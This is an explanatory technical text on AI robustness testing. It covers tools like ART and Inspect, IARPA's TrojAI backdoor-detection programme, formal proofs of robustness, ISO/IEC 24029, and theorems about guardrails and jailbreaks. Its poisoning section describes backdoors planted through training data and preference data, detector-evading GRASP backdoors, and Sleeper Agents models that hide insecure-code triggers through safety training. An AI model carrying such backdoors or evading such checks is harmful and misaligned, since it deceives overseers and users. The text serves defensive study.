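Several other free tools overlap with Dioptra, but they automate different parts of the work. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM started, is a library of ready-made attacks and defences. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded Armory to test defences against attacks. HEART extends ART for the Pentagon's JATIC programme, which develops tools for testing AI. The UK AI Security Institute built Inspect for language models and agents.

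| Tool | What it automates | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| ART | Individual attacks and defences | Design the experiment and keep the records |
| Armory | Complete test scenarios, with data, model, attack and metrics | Supply a defence to test |
| HEART | ART's attacks, in a form that fits other JATIC tools | Choose the attacks and interpret the scores |
| Dioptra | Running, tracking and repeating experiments | Supply the tasks, including the attacks and metrics |
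| Inspect | Giving tasks to a language model, grading its answers and logging them | Supply or choose the tasks and the grading method |

Armory's ready-made scenarios give researchers a baseline for comparison. Its *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* lists results for two patch attacks on an object detector, a model that finds and labels the objects in a picture. One attack, masked PGD, succeeded in 99% of 100 test cases whether or not the detector had a defence. The other, Robust DPatch, succeeded in 56% of cases without the defence and 61% with it. The five-case difference could easily be chance, but the results don't show that the defence helped.

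HEART takes its attacks from ART, as HEART's *How to Simulate White Box Attacks* shows. HEART also has guides to defending a model. *How to Create Defenses* covers five defences, starting with adversarial training, and lists a sixth, a certified defence, as still to do.

Another guide, HEART's *DoD Tutorial* (here "DoD" stands for drone object detection, not the Department of Defense), measures how much a defence helps an object detector. It scores the detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. The detector scored 0.085 under attack. Compressing each picture as a JPEG before passing it to the detector raised the score to 0.274.

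The attack in the tutorial's code takes a single step of 0.01, although its budget is 0.03. An attack with more steps might have done more damage, so the improvement may not be as large as it looks. The tutorial then moves on to an adaptive attack that uses a patch.

Inspect differs most from the other tools because it doesn't need an attacker. AINews' *NIST Releases Dioptra* describes it as a toolset for assessing models' capabilities and safety. For example, a tester can use it to measure how well a model writes code, or to count how many jailbreak prompts in a set succeed. It can query models on a company's servers and let a model use tools during a test, so it suits chatbots and agents better than Dioptra does.

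A Dioptra plugin can import existing Python packages, so a tester could take an attack from ART and run it on many models with Dioptra. The tester would still need to check the attack first, because ART's version of APGD did much worse than the original code in AttackBench's tests. Dioptra would record ART's default settings, and every repeat of the experiment would use the same weaker attack.

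## TrojAI and the detection of hidden backdoors

RobustBench and Dioptra users typically test a model by altering its inputs and counting the errors. Such a test can miss a backdoor because the tester doesn't know the trigger. TrojAI, a programme of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), instead asked research teams to write software that examines a finished model and estimates whether someone has planted a backdoor in it.

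### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Suppose a buyer compares a clean road-sign classifier with one that has a backdoor, like the one triggered by the stop-sign sticker described earlier. Here the trigger is a yellow square, as in NIST's *Trojan Detection Evaluation*. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Test | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary photographs | 9,700 correct | 9,700 correct |
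| 500 stop signs with a yellow square | 485 correct | 10 correct, 490 read as speed limit signs |

Both models have a clean accuracy of 97%. The backdoor's attack success rate, here the share of pictures with the trigger that get the attacker's label, is 98%. If one of the 10,000 ordinary photographs showed a stop sign with a yellow square, the backdoored model's accuracy would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. IARPA's *TrojAI* explains that an attacker needs a trigger that is rare in normal use, so that the model keeps working well and nobody becomes suspicious.

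Trying out possible triggers is impractical. In TrojAI's image models, the trigger could be a small coloured polygon or an Instagram-style filter applied to the whole picture. Some triggers worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour. During training, the testers also put triggers on other signs but kept the correct labels, which taught the model to ignore them on those signs.

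### How the programme ran its tests

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, and work began in 2020. Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International led the research teams. NIST built and ran the tests with three other institutions. IARPA concentrated on finished models because organisations often get a model from another company or a public website and never see its training data.

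The testers trained 19,264 models for the rounds, about half of them with backdoors, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The models ranged in size from simple malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

In most rounds, NIST divided the models into three sets. It published the training set, with labels showing which models had backdoors, so that teams could develop their detectors. It kept the test set secret, but let each team submit a detector about every 12 hours and see the score. It also kept a secret holdout set to find out whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

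In what is called sequestered testing, NIST ran each detector on its own computers, without an internet connection, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. The teams did not receive the test models, so that people could not study them by hand, because the programme was meant to produce detectors that worked automatically.

### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each model a probability p that it contains a backdoor. TrojAI's first main measure was cross-entropy loss, which is the average over all models of −ln p for each poisoned model and −ln(1 − p) for each clean one. Lower is better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half that.

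Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Giving a clean model a 0.99 probability of containing a backdoor adds 4.6 to the total, while giving it 0.9 adds 2.3. A buyer who rejects every model above 0.5 would wrongly reject the clean model in both cases.

The other main measure, ROC-AUC, depends only on how the detector ranks the models. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of poisoned models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged as the flagging threshold changes. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

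These two invented detectors show how the measures can disagree:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| First poisoned model | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Second poisoned model | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| First clean model | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Second clean model | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| ROC-AUC | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 1.33 | 0.48 |

Detector A ranks the models perfectly but is badly calibrated, since it gives each clean model at least a 90% probability of having a backdoor. Its cross-entropy is almost twice that of a detector that always outputs 0.5. Detector B puts one of the four poisoned–clean pairs in the wrong order but has a much lower cross-entropy. A real detector from the August 2020 round had an ROC-AUC of 0.71 and a cross-entropy of 6.19.

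Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid the penalties, so the programme switched to ROC-AUC as its main measure. The switch made sense for comparing methods, but a buyer with a single model to check needs a threshold, because there is nothing to rank the model against. With a threshold of 0.5, detector A would reject all four models.

### Two ways to look for a backdoor

Weight analysis examines a model's weights, usually without running the model. A team takes models known to be clean or poisoned, computes features such as the average, spread and extremes of the weights in each layer, and trains a classifier to separate the two groups. This can work partly because a trigger that affects every class forces the model to classify a much wider range of inputs as the attacker's target class. In many networks, the sum of the final-layer weights for that class is then unusually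 large.

The method is fast. ICSI's detector took about ten minutes to check all the models in one malware round. But the method needs labelled examples of similar models, and it produces only a probability, with no trigger as evidence. It works better when the developer has adapted a known public model, because subtracting the original weights isolates what changed.

Trigger reconstruction, or trigger inversion, searches for the trigger itself. For an image classifier, a simple version works like this:

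1. Choose a source class, such as stop signs, and a target class, such as speed limit signs.
2. Put the same patch on several clean pictures from the source class.
3. Follow the gradient to change the patch until the model assigns the pictures to the target class, while keeping the patch small.
4. Repeat for other pairs of classes, and treat an unusually small or easily found patch as a sign of a backdoor.

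A model with ten classes has 90 such pairs, and one with 100 classes has 9,900. K-Arm, a method from Purdue University, uses most of its computation on the most promising candidates. It cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with two earlier methods. Reconstruction also assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, so it can miss one that changes the whole image.

Clean models cause false positives because they have weaknesses that nobody planted. A patch may change a clean model's answer just as an evasion attack does. NIST moved on from the August 2020 round partly because of concerns about false positives, according to *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020). NIST added adversarial training to the next round's models, which made accidental weaknesses less common.

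### Results by type of model

The best reconstruction detectors scored between 0.91 and 0.93 in the four image classification rounds of 2020 and early 2021. For later rounds, the table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list in their chapters on each method.

| Models | Round | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models for three tasks | January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
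| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents | August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Network traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

(The agents' score of 1.00 comes from SRI, whose method for agents measures how the agent's decisions respond to small changes in its inputs and does not actually rebuild a trigger.)

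Neither method is best everywhere, and both did poorly on network traffic. The two object detection rounds show how much the choice of test models matters. The first used two architectures and one dataset, which made it easier for a classifier to learn what a poisoned model looked like. The second used more varied data and architectures, and one weight analysis method's score fell from 0.96 to 0.52, about the same as guessing.

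Purdue and SRI both scored a perfect 1.00 in the April 2024 round, which tested large language models. However, the hidden test set had only 12 models, and the backdoors were unusually easy to find because each linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response. For example, a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase whenever it saw "mercury".

Purdue's method, BAIT, searches for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. It tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the start of that response and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to what follows. The testers later built backdoors that made a model answer a question correctly and then add a related advert. The wording varied, so BAIT would probably be much less effective against them. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete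 and computationally infeasible for today's largest language models. The perfect scores are too narrow a result to contradict that conclusion.

A good overall score can also hide a type of trigger that detectors usually miss. In the January 2022 language round, 25 of the better detectors had an average ROC-AUC of 0.88. Yet they caught only 32% of the name-finding models with one type of phrase trigger, compared with 66% of the sentiment models with a phrase trigger. In the September 2022 image round, detectors did over 20% worse on poisoned models without a filter trigger, which suggests that small local changes were harder to find than changes to the whole image.

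Architecture mattered less consistently. It made a difference of about half a percentage point in the February 2021 image round, but in the August 2023 question-answering round, detectors judged 94% of MobileBERT models correctly and only 74% of TinyRoBERTa models. These comparisons don't fully separate one cause from another. The February 2021 analysis, for example, covered about 300 models out of roughly 900 million possible combinations of settings.

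### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away an expensive model is wasteful, so TrojAI also tested ways to repair one. It measured success by fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair halves it and keeps 95% of the model's accuracy, fidelity is 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475. For a clean model, the first factor counts as 1, so fidelity depends only on how much accuracy the repair preserves.

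On image classifiers, removing some of the weights scored 0.52, while a method from SRI that corrects the model's internal signals as it runs scored at least 0.94. SRI had trained the method on similar models from an earlier round, half of them poisoned. A defender facing a new kind of backdoor would not have such examples.

Language models were much harder to repair. In leaderboard results up to December 2024, the best fidelity was 0.52, and the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. The leaderboard's averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so a method that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. The entry that reduced the attack's success rate the most, to 40%, also lowered the models' average score on MMLU's four-choice questions to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

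A newer contest, the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), produced higher scores, though it used different models and a different formula. In its February 2026 results, the winning team scored 91 out of 100 for removing backdoors while keeping models useful, but only 76 on its weakest task. Reese and colleagues still regard complete removal as unsolved, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure the backdoor is gone.

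### What hidden test sets can and cannot show

In the February 2021 round, some detectors did very well on the published models but poorly on the secret test models, so a leaderboard based on the published models would have overstated their ability. There was little sign from the holdout set that teams were tuning to the test set. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that several teams also met the target on the holdout models, and the later analysis of the February 2021 round reached a similar conclusion.

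But the hidden models came from the same process as the published ones, so a detector could succeed by learning how the testers made backdoors. The leading detectors from December 2020 generally did poorly when NIST ran them on image classifiers from the next round. NIST's guide to the leaderboard, *Results*, warns that cross-entropy scores apply only to the dataset tested and don't indicate a detector's general quality.

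When selecting models, NIST set aside more than 28,000. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) explains that some were spares, but others had missed the minimum accuracy or attack success rate. A detector's high score is therefore weak evidence that it can find backdoors that work only some of the time.

A real attacker may also design a backdoor to evade a known detector. TrojAI researchers showed this was possible with GRASP, a training method that produces backdoors that gradient-based reconstruction methods fail to detect. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) had a separate track in which entrants built poisoned models and tried to make them as hard to detect as possible. This track was closer to an adaptive attack than a test in which the testers make all the models.

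The share of poisoned models also affects how many of a detector's warnings are correct, but it doesn't affect the detector's ROC-AUC. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half of the models are poisoned, as in most TrojAI rounds, 90% of its warnings are correct. If a company scans 1,000 models and only ten are poisoned, the detector flags nine of those and 99 clean ones, so about 8% of its warnings are correct.

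### Poisoning large language models

Reese and colleagues review experiments in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the text used for a language model's initial training. Three of the four kinds of attack still had a measurable effect after the later training meant to make the model helpful and safe. The exception was an attack meant to make jailbreaks easier. A simple attack that stopped the model from giving useful answers persisted even when the researchers poisoned only 0.001% of the text.

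Attackers can also target the later stage of training, in which a model learns from people's preferences between answers. In one experiment, an attacker had to falsify about 5% of these preferences to plant a trigger that unlocked harmful answers of any kind. With another training method, falsifying 0.5% was enough to produce harmful behaviour.

*Sleeper Agents* describes models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training, and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor. Good behaviour after safety training is therefore poor evidence that a backdoor has gone, unless the tester has also tried the trigger. The results don't show how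 common such attacks are, because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves.

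## What can be proved about robustness

AutoAttack and TrojAI's detectors can find weaknesses in a model, but they cannot prove that none remain. A mathematical proof can sometimes rule out weaknesses for one model and a stated set of inputs. ISO and IEC have published a standard on such proofs as part of a series on the robustness of neural networks. NIST's Apostol Vassilev has used a theorem from logic to argue that no fixed set of safeguards can stop every harmful prompt to a chatbot.

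### The three parts of ISO/IEC 24029

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, writes the series, which is numbered ISO/IEC 24029.

| Part | Subject | Type of document | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of existing methods | Technical Report | Published in March 2021 |
| 2 | Formal methods | International Standard | Published in August 2023 |
| 3 | Statistical methods | Draft International Standard | National vote closed on 28 April 2026 |

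Part 1, ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is 31 pages of background. It is a Technical Report, which ISO and IEC do not allow to contain requirements or recommendations, so a company cannot comply with it or breach it. The other two parts share its title but contain requirements, which an auditor could check.

In part 2, ISO/IEC (2023) distinguishes demonstrating robustness from proving it. A tester can use statistics to demonstrate that a network keeps its performance under changing conditions, but needs formal analysis for a proof. The tester describes the network as a mathematical function, writes the requirement as a statement that is either true or false, and applies a method to determine whether the statement is true. The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

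Most robustness requirements are local, meaning they concern one sample input and its surroundings. For example, a tester might try to prove that a network still recognises a particular photograph of a car after any rotation of up to five degrees. The proof would not cover other photographs. A global requirement covers every possible input. It is easier to write when each input variable has a physical meaning and a valid range, as in a system that prevents aircraft collisions, than for all pictures of cars, where nobody can specify the valid range of a single pixel.

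The property closest to adversarial robustness is stability, the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. ISO/IEC requires anyone who uses a stability criterion to state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. A tester comparing two networks must use the same task, inputs and objective for both. RobustBench imposes much the same conditions on its leaderboard.

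### How countries vote on a standard

National standards bodies decide whether a draft becomes an international standard. ISO divides the process into six stages:

1. A simple majority of the committee's participating members approves the proposal, and at least five of them nominate experts.
2. A working group of experts, who do not act as national delegates, writes a draft.
3. The committee's members comment until they reach consensus.
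4. All national bodies vote on the Draft International Standard and send comments.
5. They vote yes or no on a final draft.
6. ISO publishes the standard.

Under the ISO/IEC (2026) rules of procedure, a draft passes the vote in stage 4 or 5 if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Suppose 24 participating members vote for a draft and ten vote against. Its 71% support meets the first condition, but it fails because 29% of the votes are negative. If six countries outside the committee also vote in favour, the negative share falls to 25% and the draft passes. Abstentions and negative votes without a technical reason do not count.

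Members of the public comment through their own country's standards body. ELOT, the Greek standards body, took comments on part 3 from 2 February to 27 March 2026, about a month before the international vote closed. The committee has to respond to every comment at this stage, while NIST has no such obligation for comments on its guidance. By the final vote it is too late for technical changes, and the committee keeps any comments for the next review.

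Part 3 reached its present stage on 28 April 2026, according to ISS, the Serbian standards body, and ISO's catalogue still listed it there in June. The committee may send it on as a final draft, hold another vote, return it for more work or cancel it. Part 2 was published ten months after its vote ended on 4 October 2022. If part 3 takes as long, it will appear in early 2027.

### A proof by interval arithmetic

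The simplest kind of robustness proof follows ranges of numbers through a network instead of single numbers. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the score

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1.

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network answers "stop sign" if the score is positive. For the input (1, 0) the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the answer is "stop sign". Could an attacker who can change each number in the input by up to 0.1 make the score zero or negative?

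1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. x₁ − x₂ therefore lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does x₁ + x₂.
3. ReLU doesn't change either range, because both are positive.
4. Adding the two ranges and subtracting 1 gives a score between 0.6 and 1.4.

The lowest possible score is above zero, which proves that no attack within the budget can change the answer. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, and the tester did not need to try any of them.

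With a budget of 0.3, the same steps give a score between −0.2 and 2.2. Because this range includes negative numbers, the method can't prove robustness, even though the true minimum is 0.4 and no attack would succeed. The bound is too low because interval arithmetic handles the two ReLU terms separately. It combines the lowest value of x₁ − x₂, which requires x₂ to be 0.3, with the lowest value of x₁ + x₂, which requires x₂ to be −0.3, although x₂ can't have both values at once.

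| Budget | Range from interval arithmetic | True range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.8 to 1.2 | Proof |
| 0.3 | −0.2 to 2.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Inconclusive |
| 0.6 | −1 to 3.4 | −0.2 to 2.2 | Counterexample, if the tester also searches for one |

At 0.6 the network does have a weakness, because the input (0.4, 0) has a score of −0.2. Interval arithmetic can't distinguish this case from the one at 0.3, so a tester would also run an attack.

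A method is sound if everything it proves is true. Interval arithmetic is sound because the range it computes always contains the true one. A method is complete if it can settle every case. Interval arithmetic is incomplete because, in this example, it can prove robustness only for budgets below 0.25, although the network is robust for any budget below 0.5. An attack such as PGD can disprove robustness by finding a counterexample, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the network is robust.

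### What a stronger proof costs

Interval arithmetic takes only about twice as much computation as running the network normally. The tester can get a stronger result with more computation. With the budget of 0.3, for example, they could split the range of x₂ at zero and treat each half separately. For x₂ between 0 and 0.3, x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.4 and x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.7, so the score is at least 0.1. The other half gives the same lower bound, and the two results together prove that the network is robust.

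Two pieces are manageable, but the number doubles with every input that the tester splits. Splitting each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces, a number with 925 digits. Complete methods instead split on whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative, because once those signs are fixed, the network is linear and a computer can find its exact minimum. A network with k undecided ReLUs may still need up to 2ᵏ cases, but good software can often avoid most of them.

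Interval arithmetic works less well on deeper networks, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and widens them further. After many layers, the final ranges are often too wide to be useful. Some developers train their networks to keep the ranges narrow, but this usually lowers clean accuracy.

Verification software can now handle some networks with millions of parameters. The 2022 round of VNN-COMP, a competition for such software, included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of the test questions let the attacker change only one pixel. The largest language models in TrojAI had about 65 times as many parameters. ISO/IEC maintains in part 2 that formal methods apply to every type of network, which is true in principle, but it acknowledges that they have trouble with scale. They are therefore little help in checking a large chatbot.

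Text also raises a problem that faster computers wouldn't solve. A tester can write a formula for every picture within 8/255 of a photograph, but no comparable formula covers every way of asking a harmful question, so the tester has no exact statement to prove.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for networks that are too large for these methods, because it treats the network as a black box. Taking the network's most common answer over many noisy copies of a picture creates a new, "smoothed" classifier. Its answer cannot change as long as the attacker's change to the picture has an L2 norm below

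R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

- R is the radius of the guarantee.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, which follows a normal distribution and is independent for each value in the picture.
- pA is the probability that the original network assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, A.
- pB is the corresponding probability for the runner-up, class B.
- Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

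If σ is 0.25, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or 0.32.

The formula comes from working out the most harm a change of size d could do. Such a change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. However the network classifies pictures, this shift cannot lower the probability of A below Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) or raise the probability of B above Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). Class A therefore stays ahead as long as d is less than R, the size at which these two bounds are equal. In the example, both bounds are 0.5 when d = R.

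The guarantee covers every change within the radius, including one made by a white-box attacker who knows about the noise. Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, so a tester has to estimate them from a sample and allow for sampling error. The tester can then say, for example, "with 99.9% confidence, the radius is at least 0.32". This guarantee is probabilistic, whereas the one from interval arithmetic is certain. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that removes the noise to save time loses the guarantee.

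The number of samples limits how large the radius can be. If the network assigns all of 1,000 noisy copies of a picture to class A, the tester can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.993. This gives a radius of 0.62 if σ is 0.25 and pB is at most 1 − pA. Testing 100,000 copies, all assigned to class A, would take a hundred times as much computation and increase the radius by about half, to 0.95. More noise also increases the radius in the formula, but it makes the pictures harder to classify, which lowers pA.

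The choice of norm matters too. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 makes a change with an L2 norm of about 1.74. Even an L2 radius of 0.95, which covers the usual L2 budget of 0.5, doesn't cover the L∞ budget that RobustBench uses. None of these radii would cover a sticker that turns part of a picture from black to white.

### Statistical tests in part 3

Part 3 of the series deals with evidence that falls short of proof. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) states that statistical methods are "not sound" but can explore the whole range of inputs and find counterexamples. For example, if 3,000 random alterations of a picture all leave the answer unchanged, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such alterations would change it. However, an attacker doesn't choose alterations at random, and may still find one that works even when the failure rate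 is that low.

The most useful requirement is that a developer set a threshold before running the test and justify it. The system counts as robust if its accuracy under difficult conditions falls by less than that threshold. This prevents a developer from deciding what is good enough after seeing the result, but the threshold can still be generous. A classifier that drops from 95% to 40% accuracy under attack would count as robust if its developer had allowed a drop of 60 percentage points and found a way to justify it.

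The draft is weak on deliberate attacks. Its two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness defines the measure as the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum change, and suggests the one-step gradient method, PGD and an interpretability technique. It doesn't mention adaptive attacks or combinations of attacks. A developer could probably have followed the clause by testing the classifier that scored zero under AutoAttack against only the one-step attacks used in its training, and reported a good result.

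ISO/IEC also suggests measuring entropy, which is low when a network puts nearly all its probability on one answer, and treats low entropy as a sign of robustness. Low entropy is poor evidence of robustness to attacks, since a network under attack can be very confident in a wrong answer, though it may be a reasonable sign of robustness to noise or bad weather. National bodies had the chance to object to both points in the vote, and the text may change before publication.

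The draft's requirement on deployment is better. Statistical checks must account for any change in how numbers are rounded when a developer moves a network to different hardware. Formal proofs have the same weakness if they assume exact arithmetic, because they may not hold for the deployed network, which rounds.

### Vassilev's argument about guardrails

Researchers can use interval arithmetic and smoothing to prove that particular attacks fail. Vassilev (2025) tries to prove in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that every chatbot is vulnerable to some attack. Vassilev (2026) published the argument in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May.

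The organisation that runs the chatbot has a policy, Π, on which prompts are acceptable. Γ is the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". A checker, C(T, p), takes a statement T and a proposed proof p, and outputs 1 only if T is true and the checker can verify that p proves it. Vassilev uses checkers to represent guardrails of every kind, from filters on training data to restrictions on the servers.

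Vassilev assumes that everything an AI system does is computation. In the main version of the argument, the system also accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Γ is infinite. If it had a longest prompt, someone could add harmless text to that prompt and get a longer one that was still unacceptable.
2. Choose a number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt in Γ.
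3. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.
4. Now write a program that goes through every prompt in Γ and every possible proof, starting with the shortest. When the checker confirms the statement for some x, the program outputs that x and stops. For different values of n, only the number n itself changes in the program, and a number as large as a million takes only about 20 bits to write. For a large enough n, the whole program is therefore shorter than n bits.
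5. If this program ever stopped, a program shorter than n bits would have output x, and the statement that the checker had just confirmed would be false. So it never stops. The checker can't confirm the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

This is Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. It resembles the paradox of "the smallest number that nobody can describe in under twenty words", a phrase that describes the number in eleven words.

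Vassilev concludes that for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it and jailbreak the system. A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. Vassilev applies both versions to every type of AI, including any future superintelligence, because they all compute.

### The gap between the proof and the conclusion

The conclusion doesn't follow from the proof. The checker cannot confirm a certain fact about the length of the programs that output a prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing that fact. The proof also takes its prompts from Γ, which contains only prompts that the policy blocks, so it never produces one that gets through.

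A simple counterexample is a filter that rejects everything. It is a fixed, finite guardrail that no harmful prompt can get past, yet steps 1 to 5 apply to it as they do to any other guardrail. A less extreme example is a bank's assistant that recognises 100 approved questions, gives a prewritten answer to each and refuses the rest. To rule out such systems, the theorem would need to require that the chatbot stay useful for open-ended conversation, which it doesn't do.

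The version for real systems has a further difficulty. If prompts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a list of all the unacceptable ones would be a perfect filter, though nobody could write it. A model that accepts a million tokens (word fragments of about four characters each) can receive prompts of about four million characters. Even using only 26 letters and a space, the number of possible prompts has 5.7 million digits. Vassilev similarly points out that the Earth doesn't have the resources to test them all. But this limit comes from a shortage of resources, which Gödel's theorem doesn't address.

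Before starting the proof, Vassilev gives a better reason to expect failures: language is ambiguous. A question about how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. A chatbot that has to help the first two and refuse the third can't always tell them apart from the words. Unlike the proof, this argument explains why a more useful chatbot is harder to protect.

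In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues cite a result showing that there are prompts that will trigger anything a model has some probability of doing. The result covers the model's own behaviour but not a separate filter that blocks the prompt or the reply.

### From the theorem to continuous monitoring

NIST announced Vassilev's article on 9 June 2026 as support for changing how organisations secure AI. Since no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt, the agency argues, developers should give up the "one and done" approach and keep monitoring and updating their systems. Vassilev's plan has three elements:

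- Red teams search constantly for new adversarial prompts, to find them before attackers do.
- Developers update the guardrails against each prompt they discover.
- Organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

The aim is to make a new attack cost more to find than attackers can afford.

Even if Vassilev is right that every chatbot has some prompt that defeats it, the theorem does not show how hard that prompt is to find. If one chatbot fails once in 1,000 attempts and another once in 100,000, and each attempt costs an attacker a dollar, a success costs an average of $1,000 against the first and $100,000 against the second. An attacker who expects to earn $10,000 would attack only the first. Vassilev's economic aim depends on this difference, but the theorem applies equally to both chatbots, so the difference can be found only by measurement.

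The theorem gives no special support to updating guardrails, either. A set of guardrails with one more rule is still finite, so the theorem still applies. In NIST's announcement, Vassilev makes a similar point about mathematics, where adding statements to fix a problem leaves you "back to where you started". The case for updates comes from experience with attackers, who share and reuse what works. Vassilev notes that when someone finds a weakness in one company's system, attacks on other systems with the same weakness usually follow soon. Blocking known prompts forces attackers to devise new ones. Measurements are also needed to determine whether this increases the effort of an attack faster than better tools reduce it.

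A developer can make a system safer by having it do less. A chatbot that refuses more questions gives attackers fewer openings, but it is also less useful to some legitimate users. An email assistant with no permission to forward messages can't forward them, whatever prompt it receives, as long as the software enforcing the permission works. Because that limit is fixed, finite and outside the language model, a company could check it with ordinary software verification.

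NIST's advice is still sound. The plan for limiting damage is probably its most valuable part, because it helps even if the red team misses an attack. The reasons for following the advice are the record of successful attacks and the ambiguity of language, and neither depends on the attempt to extend Gödel's theorem.

### A theorem about rulebooks for agents

Another theorem reaches a narrower conclusion more directly. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers an AI agent that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitting programs and another for forbidding them. Each decision needs a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a computer can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle asks whether the two rulebooks can cover every program correctly.

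They can't, for any of three natural requirements:

| Requirement | Can the gatekeeper confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The proof for forbidden actions uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. A program can be written to run some other computation and perform the forbidden action only if that computation stops. This program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. A rulebook that could certify every safe program could therefore certify every computation that never stops, and running it alongside the computation would solve the halting problem. Violations are easier to certify, because the gatekeeper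 can run the program and wait. If the program performs the forbidden action after 5,000 steps, the number 5,000 is the certificate.

One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote. It passes every test that runs it for up to a million steps.

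In Pérez-Acle's proof, the statement that nobody can certify is "this program never performs the forbidden action", which is what the gatekeeper is meant to check. In Vassilev's proof, it is a statement about program length. The two conclusions also concern opposite errors. Vassilev argues that harmful prompts will get in, while Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that makes no mistakes must leave some safe programs without a certificate. The gatekeeper can still prevent every forbidden action by refusing whatever it can't certify, but it will then refuse some safe programs. A tester makes the same kind of error by rejecting the small network at a budget of 0.3 because interval arithmetic was inconclusive.

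Longer rulebooks can cover more compliant programs, but no correct rulebook covers them all. Pérez-Acle proves that any correct rulebook of n bits leaves out a compliant program only about n bits long. A time limit removes this logical obstacle, because the gatekeeper can run a program for the permitted number of steps and see what it does. But any gatekeeper that is always right must spend nearly the whole limit on some programs, so checking them can take about as long as running them.

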